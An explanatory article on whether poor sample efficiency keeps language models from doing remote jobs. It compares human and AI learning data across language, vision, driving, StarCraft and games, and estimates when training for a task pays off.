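# Sample efficiency as an obstacle to AI that can do remote work, and whether new architectures are needed

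## Sample efficiency, remote work and the argument that connects them

Sample efficiency measures how much data a learner needs before it can do something well. Someone who picks up a card game in ten rounds is more sample-efficient than someone who needs fifty. Machine learning researchers have long applied the term to programs that play games or control robots. It is now also central to a dispute about language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from vastly more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Some researchers and commentators think this will keep AI out of whole occupations until somebody invents a different kind of system. Others expect the current kind to become capable of that work anyway, through sheer scale if necessary, and still others think the comparison with people is poorly framed.

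### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. The probabilities the model returns for a given text depend on its weights (or parameters), which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The weights start at random values, so the output is noise at first.

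Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run a huge body of text through the model and compare each prediction with the token that actually comes next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so it is about 1.39 if that probability was 25% and about 0.11 if it was 90%. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model learns grammar, chemistry and Python without being taught them explicitly, because they help it predict the text. Dwarkesh Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

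A pretrained model continues documents rather than doing what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it by continuing the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Many of these examples come from paid experts. Patel describes job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, for people to turn legacy documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

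In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, if the task is to repair a faulty program, the model makes many complete attempts, known as rollouts, and an automatic checker marks each one by whether the program then passes its tests. Training then makes the choices in the successful rollouts more probable. Patel compares this to manufacturing data, because developers use computing power to find good attempts, and the model learns to predict them much as it learned to predict internet text. But if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, and Patel gives this as the reason developers need so many expert examples before RL can start.

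A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can still learn within a session, because its output depends on all the text in its context, including instructions, worked examples and corrections. This is called in-context learning. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2025, Patel described drafting essays with a model whose first few suggested paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. With his versions in its context, the model began to make good suggestions for the next paragraph. It lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

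### What the number measures

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls an algorithm sample-efficient if it gets the most out of every sample and learns from only a few. To compare algorithms one needs something stricter. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, fixes a task and a score and defines

sample efficiency = 1 / S,

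where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task. One could instead fix the number of samples and compare the scores, but scores are hard to interpret. Twice the points in a video game need not mean playing twice as well, whereas needing twice the samples for the same result is plainly half the efficiency. Some writers go further and treat this kind of efficiency as the core of intelligence itself, François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, among them.

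The formula has no term for the learner's prior knowledge. This matters little when all the algorithms start as untrained networks, but it seriously distorts comparisons with people.

In Patel's example, a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, counting from the first lesson. But a driver also needs to know what a road is and how heavy objects move, so one could instead count from birth. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours, more than 4,000 times as many. Both counts are valid, but someone who wanted to build a driver from nothing would care about the 93,000 hours rather than the 20 that matter to a driving instructor.

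The same thing happened with Atari games, which were a standard test for RL in the 2010s. DQN, a game-playing program from 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, while a human player needed two hours. *RL²* (2016) attributes this difference largely to "the lack of a good prior", a prior being what a learner assumes about the world before it sees any data on the task. The human player already knew about ladders, enemies and gravity, which DQN had to learn from the pixels while also learning the game.

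For language models there are three starting points to keep apart.

- **Learning from scratch.** The weights are random, and the samples are all the tokens of pretraining. The most dramatic comparisons with people come from here; Patel's range for the human advantage runs from thousands of times to millions.
- **Adding a skill by changing the weights.** The starting point is a model that has already been through pretraining, and the samples are expert examples, practice tasks or rollouts. The nearest human equivalent is an educated adult taking a course.
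- **Learning within the context.** The weights stay as they are, and the samples are whatever examples or corrections the session contains, often no more than a handful.

A model can do very badly by one of these measures and well by another. It needs trillions of tokens of pretraining to learn from scratch, but that pretraining supplies the prior that lets it pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. So the claim that people are a million times more sample-efficient than AI, even if true of learning from scratch, does not establish how fast a trained model could learn one company's invoicing rules.

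Sample efficiency also depends on whether a sample means a task or an attempt, especially when developers add a skill through RL. According to Patel, a common RL method has the model produce hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, so a thousand practice tasks could mean a million attempts. The number of tasks matters to someone who has to pay experts to write them, but the number of attempts is the one to use when comparing the model with a student, who does a textbook exercise once or twice.

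### Remote work and the drop-in remote worker

Robotics has progressed more slowly than language and vision, so most of the argument about AI and jobs concerns work at a computer. Epoch AI, a research group, defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. To estimate how common it is, the group had the language model GPT-4o label the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and checked a small sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote.

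An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs, paying 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. By Epoch AI's labels, only 13% of occupations have five most important tasks that can all be done remotely. Epoch AI attributes the difference to Dingel and Neiman's looser standard, which was what people could manage from home in a pandemic. Epoch AI calculates that fully automating remote work would double the US economy even under pessimistic assumptions.

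An AI that could replace a remote employee, rather than only automate many remote tasks, is usually called a "drop-in remote worker". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software, and can work alone for weeks to finish a large project. Such an agent would fit into an existing job with little change by the employer, whereas weaker systems need new workflows and infrastructure around them before they become useful.

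Aschenbrenner also described the "onboarding problem", the obstacle most directly related to sample efficiency. He compared GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, to a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who has not yet read the company's documents or message history or talked to the team. A new hire is not much use at that point but becomes useful within a month. He thought that very long contexts might be enough to close this gap by giving the model all the relevant material to read.

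Others have used the same comparison to a hire. In an October 2025 interview excerpted on Simon Willison's weblog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern", and that the agents of the time could not yet fill that role. This standard is stricter than the one in most tests of AI at work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for instance, measures automation on real freelance projects. A freelancer typically receives a brief and hands over a result, while an employee is also expected to get better at the job over time.

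### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that sample efficiency stands between present AI and the drop-in remote worker goes roughly like this:

1. People learn from far less data than AI models do.
2. Jobs demand learning that nobody can do in advance, because it concerns this firm, this client or a problem that first came up this morning.
3. Present methods cannot supply that learning.
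4. So AI that can hold a remote job needs a new architecture.

Every one of these is in dispute.

Models clearly train on far more data than people learn from. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But the largest ratios between the two describe learning from scratch, which no employer needs a model to do, so the argument about work depends on a large gap remaining after pretraining. Patel believes it does, and points out that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while models still take the output of hundreds of experts per skill. This comparison is better evidence for the argument than any total of pretraining tokens, though it shows what developers currently pay for, which may be more than they need.

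Patel accepts that jobs differ in how much of the work can be learned beforehand. Accountants and analysts spend much of their time on common tasks, which developers can bring into distribution, meaning they make the training data similar enough to the tasks that the model handles them reliably. This training can be extremely inefficient and still be worthwhile, because one trained model serves billions of sessions. But some occupations involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. Patel includes software engineering among them, and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's 2025 essay, thought that AI was limited on most useful tasks by something other than its ability to learn on the job. At the time, agents fell short of what a software engineer could do in three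 hours, which he blamed on poor agentic skills and confusion. The three-hour figure is long out of date, but when an AI fails at work, it is still useful to ask, as he did, whether more learning on the job would have prevented the failure.

The sharpest disagreement is over what present methods can supply. Patel's 2025 essay compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, the teacher sends her away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. This wouldn't work however good the notes were, and notes are roughly what users can give a model whose weights stay fixed. Greenblatt replied that RL could come to resemble human learning on the job. People notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. A model could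 do the same, but at present it would do it worse because it is less reliable at judging its own work and learns less from each update. He regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

People at the leading laboratories have been even more optimistic. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove "not as difficult as it seems". Continual learning means continuing to learn after deployment without losing older abilities. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

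### Two senses of "architecture"

The last step of the argument infers from the failure of present methods that a new architecture is needed. This inference can be almost trivial or very bold, depending on what "architecture" means. In the narrow sense, it means the layout of a network. Nearly all leading language models share one layout, the transformer, a stack of layers in which each token's representation draws on those of the tokens before it. In the wide sense, it also includes the training objective, the learning rule that changes the weights, and any memory the system has.

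If no current method can give a model the learning that a job demands, some part of the method has to change. That means a new architecture is needed in the wide sense, more or less by definition, but not necessarily in the narrow sense, because the training might change while the transformer stays the same.

People in the debate use "architecture" in both senses. Albert Gu, in *More learning, less data*, infers from human learning that some better "learning algorithm, objective function, architecture, or a combination" must exist. He lists architecture as one of several candidates, which is the narrow sense. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* uses the wide sense. It describes two companies looking for new architectures, but the plans of one, Flapping Airplanes, include new loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces) and perhaps a replacement for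 gradient descent, all of which could be tried on an ordinary transformer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed want agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, "totally curable" with the ideas behind a modified learning rule, which is also a new architecture only in the wide sense.

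On the other side, Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning are the whole foundation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that all three are already in place. But reasoning models came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which changed the training objective and not the transformer. If a new training objective counts as a new architecture, as it does under the wide definition, then reasoning was a new architecture when it arrived.

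Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction is hard to classify for the same reason. He compared pretraining to skimming a dense mathematics textbook once at great speed, whereas a human student reads a few pages, discusses them, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. He expected the laboratories to find a way to make models learn more like the student, through RL, self-play and synthetic data. If they succeed, people who use "architecture" narrowly will say that the transformer was enough, while those who use it broadly will say that a new architecture was needed.

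## How large the gap between people and models is

### Counting words

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, which gives about 210 million words by adulthood. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. He compares it with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

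Dividing 10 trillion tokens by 200 million words gives a ratio of 50,000, and 100 trillion tokens gives 500,000. The ratio reaches a million only for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Patel also treats words and tokens as the same thing. Since a token is about three quarters of a word, 210 million words are about 280 million tokens, which lowers the range to between 36,000 and 360,000. The gap is still enormous, but "a million" is near the top of the range his own figures give.

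Researchers who study children's language usually count fewer words than Patel does. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. It uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 100,000 to 1 million words a month. Patel's rate of nearly 12 million a year is at the top of that range, so if anything he understates the gap. *Baby Scale* (2026) estimates 10 to 100 million words for children and 1 to 10 trillion for large models, which is 10,000 to a million times as many.

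*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats all such comparisons as accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, because web text is very different from speech addressed to a child who can look around and answer back. That seems about right.

### What the words buy

A more serious problem is that sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of performance, and people and models end up at different levels. Pretraining gives a leading model more knowledge of law, chemistry and programming than any one adult has. Some of its trillions of training tokens went toward that breadth, but nobody knows how many.

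Grammar is one area where researchers can hold the level of skill roughly fixed. The best entries in the first BabyLM Challenge used LTG-BERT, a transformer with several recent optimizations, and trained on at most 100 million words. They beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the challenge's tests. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* likewise reports close-to-human grammatical competence from the best models trained on a child-sized number of words. So for grammar alone, the gap may be small. The comparison favors the models in one way, because the challenge's rules let entrants train a model on the same text many times but count it only once. Grammar is also a small part of what an adult has learned from language.

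Even for a single skill there may be no fixed ratio. Frank used parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modeled the probability that a child says a given word as

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ)),

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. Ability grows with age t as κ log t plus constants, so the odds that the child says the word grow as t to the power κ. If every hour of speech taught the child as much as the hour before, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates run from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, a doubling of age multiplies the odds by about 2,000.

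Frank then trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and got κ values around 1. Their word learning did not speed up the way children's does. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing speed mature, because they use the language they already know to work out the rest, or both. His evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, and it is weak evidence about much larger models. Those models do learn new words from context, but he notes that they typically gain this ability only after far more data than any child receives.

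Careful teaching by parents probably doesn't explain the gap. Frank points out that parents do not usually adjust their speech to the child's level, and the many BabyLM entrants who trained their models on simple text first mostly gained little from it.

### Evolution as pretraining

A common objection to these counts is that people are born with brains shaped by evolution over a very long time, which should be counted as a kind of pretraining.

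Patel replies that the genome is too small for evolution to have handed down anything like a trained network's weights. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. It has about three billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it is one of four letters. Patel thinks that evolution found good settings and loss functions for learning, and that the brain does the equivalent of training its weights within a lifetime.

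This limits how much information people inherit, but a small amount of information can make a large difference. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces, yet a better program can greatly reduce the data needed. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), the most thorough attempt to explain the gap away, Samuel Knoche looks for inherited traits that would fit within the limit. One candidate is curiosity. Some Atari games give rewards so rarely that a program exploring at random almost never finds one. An agent called Agent57, which also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set.

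Evolution therefore probably explains part of the gap, mostly by having produced a better learner. This weakens it as a defense of current methods, since critics say a better learner is what those methods lack. Evolution also explains less about recent skills. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, as *Reading Without a Reader* points out, and unlike speech it has to be taught to every child. Spreadsheets are a few decades old, so evolution can only have helped people use them through general abilities.

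Patel adds that evolution also can't explain why developers still need hundreds of experts for each new skill, since pretraining should already have made up for what evolution gave people.

### Sensory data

Children also see, hear and touch things, and a word count leaves all of this out. The best-known estimate comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave it in a Harvard lecture. LeCun (2024) took 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years:

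2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

He put a language model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the four-year-old has taken in almost 60 times as much data as the model.

LeCun's figure of ten bytes a second per fiber is too high. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) reports recordings from guinea pig retinas that were shown motion in natural scenes. It estimates that about 100,000 cells send 875,000 bits a second, or roughly 9 bits a second per cell. A human retina has about a million such cells, so each eye would send around 10 million bits a second, an eighth of what LeCun's figure implies.

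LeCun's own estimates have since moved in the same direction. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a Paris conference in 2026 that the child's visual data and all the text on the internet each come to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's sixtyfold lead has disappeared, partly because LeCun now counts more text.

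Knoche extends the calculation to age twelve using the measured retinal rate, and adds only 20% for the second eye because both eyes see nearly the same scene. By this estimate, the child receives about 300 terabytes, which is about 4 times the 80 terabytes in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. Counting the information in the text rather than its storage size raises the ratio to about 15.

The comparison also depends heavily on where one measures, which can change whether a person or a model has received more data. This makes it hard to base much on byte counts. According to *The restless brain*, about 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it and only 10⁴ arrive at the input layer of the visual cortex. At 10⁴ bits a second, a twelve-year-old has received about 250 gigabytes, or one three-hundredth of the text corpus. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate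 by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that all human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second, compared with 10⁹ coming in from the senses.

People who lack a sense are better evidence. Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the same argument about deafblind people. By his recollection, vision and hearing supply more than 99.5% of the data that reaches the brain. If so, by Knoche's method, a deafblind twelve-year-old has received perhaps 1.5 terabytes of data, about a fiftieth of the text corpus.

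This is a strong argument against raw volume of data as the explanation. Sensory experience could still matter, because a deafblind child handles objects and deals with people who respond, and a little data that the learner has sought out may teach more than years of video. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. This part of his argument is weaker, because he gives no count and a child of signing parents sees a lot of language.

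If sensory data should count, Patel guesses that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Assuming 10 to 100 billion tokens for the person and 10 to 100 trillion for the model, the model's total would be 100 to 10,000 times the person's.

### Driving and StarCraft

A teenager's 20 hours of driving practice become about 93,000 hours if all waking time since birth is counted. Patel says that even the larger figure is at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed. He doesn't give the companies' totals, but Knoche reports about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads for Waymo and 10 billion miles for Tesla customers using its supervised driving system. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo, or about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, and 330 million hours for Tesla, or about 3,600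 times. Only Tesla's total is within Patel's range.

Neither total measures how much driving the systems needed to learn. The totals can be too high because both fleets keep adding miles after the cars can drive, and Tesla does not have to train on every mile its customers drive. Waymo's can also be too low because it leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo trains on.

Knoche also thinks that a car is an unfair test of how well AI can learn, because the driving network has to fit on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Leading language models typically run on machines with some 70 times as much memory, and the brain has over a hundred trillion synapses. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same error, so some of those billions of miles may be making up for the network's small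 size. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by driving a car with a far larger network.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had no such limit on memory. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which Knoche converts to about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself, and he calculates from the published training speed that it took about 13,300 years of self-play to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league. A person can become competitive in well under a year, though that is a lower standard than Grandmaster. The 13,300 years are also the total for twelve training setups running in parallel, or about 1,100 years each.

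Counting a person's life experience also reduces the ratio here, from over 13,000 to about 1,000. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and 13,300 years of continuous play are about 117 million hours. A company with plenty of computing power and few real examples could reasonably not count self-play as data, because it requires only computing power. Byrnes rejects this approach for comparisons with people, and says that the 40 million games of self-play by a similar program, AlphaZero, remain an important fact about how it learns.

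### A game without familiar cues

Counting a person's whole childhood as part of their training is crude, since most of it has nothing to do with StarCraft. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) took a more direct approach in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by making people's prior knowledge useless.

The researchers built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They did not tell players the goal. They then changed how the game looked or how its controls worked, but kept the layout and shortest solution the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

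| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
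| Objects hidden among identical decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues masked together | 20 or more | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. The most useful knowledge was very general. Hiding where the objects were slowed players more than hiding only what they were. With everything masked, players moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing, so the average for this version may well understate its difficulty.

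To check whether the changes had simply made the game visually harder, Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Masking the objects, their meaning or their uses made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

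The most useful numbers on the gap come from two versions of a simple game that both people and the agent could finish. People needed about 3,000 key presses in the ordinary version and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures, while the agent needed about 4 million in each. Removing some of the familiar cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, fully masking the familiar cues slowed people 11-fold. If it slowed them as much in the simple game, they would still have an advantage of about 120-fold.

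Visual knowledge thus seems to account for about one of the three orders of magnitude in the gap. The masked players still knew that things fall, that the left key moves you left and that games have goals, so a better learning algorithm does not explain all of the remaining hundredfold gap. The agent is also dated, and later RL programs need far fewer steps.

### How much of the gap is unfair comparison

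Knoche concludes that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, which set people who have already learned a great deal against untrained networks, children with five senses against models trained on text, and whole brains against networks small enough to fit in a car. He also gives an economic reason. Internet text has been so plentiful that developers usually did better by adding more of it than by working out how to learn more from each page, so present models are a poor guide to how little data the technology could need. He expects known kinds of technique to close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation per example.

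Byrnes, whose views the essay criticizes, agreed in the comments that a few dozen hours of driving lessons are not comparable to Waymo's training data, because a teenager also has life experience. But he argued that nobody can run the fair comparison. It would require a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours with minimal instruction. This would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have used it. Byrnes infers that the brain can do something that no existing algorithm can, even when both get the same data.

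Knoche conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new situations, but he doubted they would look exotic. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn, from about two years of varied driving, to drive as well as a person. The larger program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer.

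The corrected figures mostly support Byrnes's claim that a gap exists. Even counting every waking hour since birth as human experience, AI systems used tens to thousands of times as much experience as people in driving and about a thousand times as much in StarCraft. But Knoche is right that the corrections are large, and they seriously weaken any argument that relies on a factor of a million. Every AI system in the table below started from random weights.

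| What is compared | Person's count starts at | Person | AI system | AI's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, Patel's figures | Birth | 200 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000–500,000 times |
| Language, *Baby Scale* | Birth | 10–100 million words | 1–10 trillion words | 10,000–1,000,000 times |
| Grammar only, BabyLM | Birth | Under 100 million words | Up to 100 million words, repeated | About equal |
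| Language and all senses, Patel's guess | Birth | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100–10,000 times |
| Bytes of vision against bytes of text, to age 12 | Birth | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | About a quarter |
| Driving, Waymo | First lesson | 20 hours | 6.7 million hours | 330,000 times |
| Driving, Waymo | Birth | 93,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 70 times |
| Driving, Tesla | First lesson | 20 hours | 330 million hours | 17 million times |
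| Driving, Tesla | Birth | 93,000 hours | 330 million hours | 3,600 times |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | First game | Under a year | 13,300 years | Over 13,000 times |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Birth | 117,000 hours | 117 million hours | 1,000 times |
| Simple platform game | First attempt, familiar cues | 3,000 key presses | 4 million actions | 1,300 times |
| Simple platform game | First attempt, unfamiliar textures | 6,500 key presses | 4 million actions | 600 times |

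## How much of a remote job has to be learned on the job

A bookkeeper who joins a new firm already knows how to match invoices to payments, reconcile a bank account and prepare a tax return. She still has to learn that one supplier bills twice every March, that the sales team enters refunds in the wrong column, and that the finance director wants to hear about large discrepancies by phone. Matching invoices is much the same at thousands of firms, so AI developers can collect examples and train a model on them before any employer buys the model. They can't do this for facts like the supplier's double billing, because the firm keeps its records private, the facts change, and some of them didn't exist when training ended.

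A remote job is therefore a mixture of common tasks, which many employers want done in much the same way, and local knowledge, which concerns one employer, client or project. Poor sample efficiency costs the developer money on common tasks, but it can entirely prevent the model from doing work that depends on local knowledge, because there may be only one example to learn from. Some local knowledge is in a handbook or a price list, which a model can read at the start of a session. The hardest kind to supply is unwritten knowledge, which colleagues pass on by correcting a newcomer's mistakes.

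### Whether learning is what holds models back

In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for "their ability to build up context, interrogate their own failures" and make small improvements as they practice. A model might do a task adequately on the first attempt and be no better on the hundredth, because the user has no lasting way to teach it. Patel ran into this problem when he used models for tasks related to his podcast.

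He expected the written notes in his saxophone comparison to be brittle and to work badly in some fields. He also considered letting a model turn a user's feedback into practice tasks with automatic checks and train itself on them, but he thought this would not be flexible enough to replace ordinary learning on the job.

Greenblatt thought that other weaknesses usually stop a model before learning does. He accepted that learning might be the limit for Patel's podcast work, but thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably fix it. In his view, an AI could run that training itself, and only a product that made it easy was missing. He guessed that developers had not built more elaborate on-the-job training into their products because they could get bigger improvements elsewhere with less effort. This inference is fairly weak, since developers might also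 hold back because of customers' privacy or the cost of keeping separate weights for each customer.

To find out how much of a given job has to be learned on the job, one could start a model and a competent newcomer on the same morning, with the same briefing and the same corrections. If the model's work is worse on the first day, very little of the difference can come from what the newcomer has learned there. If the two are equal on the first day and the newcomer is well ahead after three months, learning on the job probably explains the lead. A test of AI at work isolates learning only if it gives each learner a chance to gain experience and measures how much each improves, which most of the well-known tests do not do.

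### Paying for training once

Patel accepts that very inefficient training can be worthwhile, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers can handle. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines a person with a strange learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would take longer than a lifetime and the graduate could work on only one project at a time. A model can get through the same reading in a single training run, and every copy of it then has the skill.

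The number of times a task has to come up before training for it pays is

n = C / s,

where C is the one-off cost of training the model to do the task, and s is the saving each time the model does it instead of a person.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 200 experts each spend 50 hours, at $100 an hour, writing examples and marking schemes for one skill. That costs $1 million, and the computing costs another $1 million, so C is $2 million. A person charges $200 for the task, which is the median price of a project in the Remote Labor Index. Running the model costs $30, close to the $31 per task in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in that test. Somebody also spends $20 worth of time checking the result. The saving is then $150, and

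n = 2,000,000 / 150 ≈ 13,300 tasks.

| Illustrative task | Times a year | Time to recover $2 million | Most that training could cost and still pay back in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to thousands of employers | 1,000,000 | 5 days | $150 million |
| Common within one very large company | 10,000 | 16 months | $1.5 million |
| One team's weekly report | 50 | 267 years | $7,500 |
| One client's month-end procedure | 12 | 1,111 years | $1,800 |

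For the common task, the developer could spend 75 times as much on training and still recover the money within a year, so the model wouldn't need human sample efficiency. For the client's month-end procedure, the budget is $1,800, which buys 18 hours of an expert's time and leaves nothing for computing. If the cost of training is roughly proportional to the amount of data, the model would have to learn the procedure from about a thousandth of the data it needed for the common task, while an employee might learn it from a colleague in an afternoon.

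The knowledge also has to stay true long enough to recover the cost of training. If the client changes its accounting software after six months, the developer has only six repetitions in which to recover that cost, and the budget falls to $900. For a problem that comes up only once, the budget is $150.

The example is too pessimistic about rare tasks in one respect, because it treats each one as an entirely new skill. A model that has learned bookkeeping in general should need much less training to learn one client's version of it. An employer can also put instructions in the prompt at almost no cost, if somebody can write them down. How much these two shortcuts help has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the break-even formula.

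Even if models never acquired local knowledge, employers might need far fewer people. Suppose five bookkeepers each spend one day a week on work that requires local knowledge of their clients. If the firm can separate that work from the rest, one person can do all of it and the model can do everything else. But if any routine invoice might require that knowledge, a person has to look at every invoice, and the firm saves much less. So the share of a job that requires local knowledge matters less than whether that work can be separated from the rest.

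### Tests in which the model gets all the information

The broadest evidence on common tasks comes from the MIT FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the O\*NET database. They kept only tasks with a substantial written part, for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then wrote about 12,000 specific examples and gave each to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated every answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would receive it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

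Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The success rate was lowest in law, at just under 50%, and highest in the written parts of installation and repair work, at 69%.

The researchers were mainly interested in how success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted the formula

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T,

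where T is the number of minutes that a person would need. It gives a success rate of about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. This is a surprisingly gentle decline. METR, a group that tests AI models, had earlier found a slope of −1.08 on programming and research tasks. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at some length, the MIT slope predicts about 53% for tasks ten times as long, while METR's predicts about 34%.

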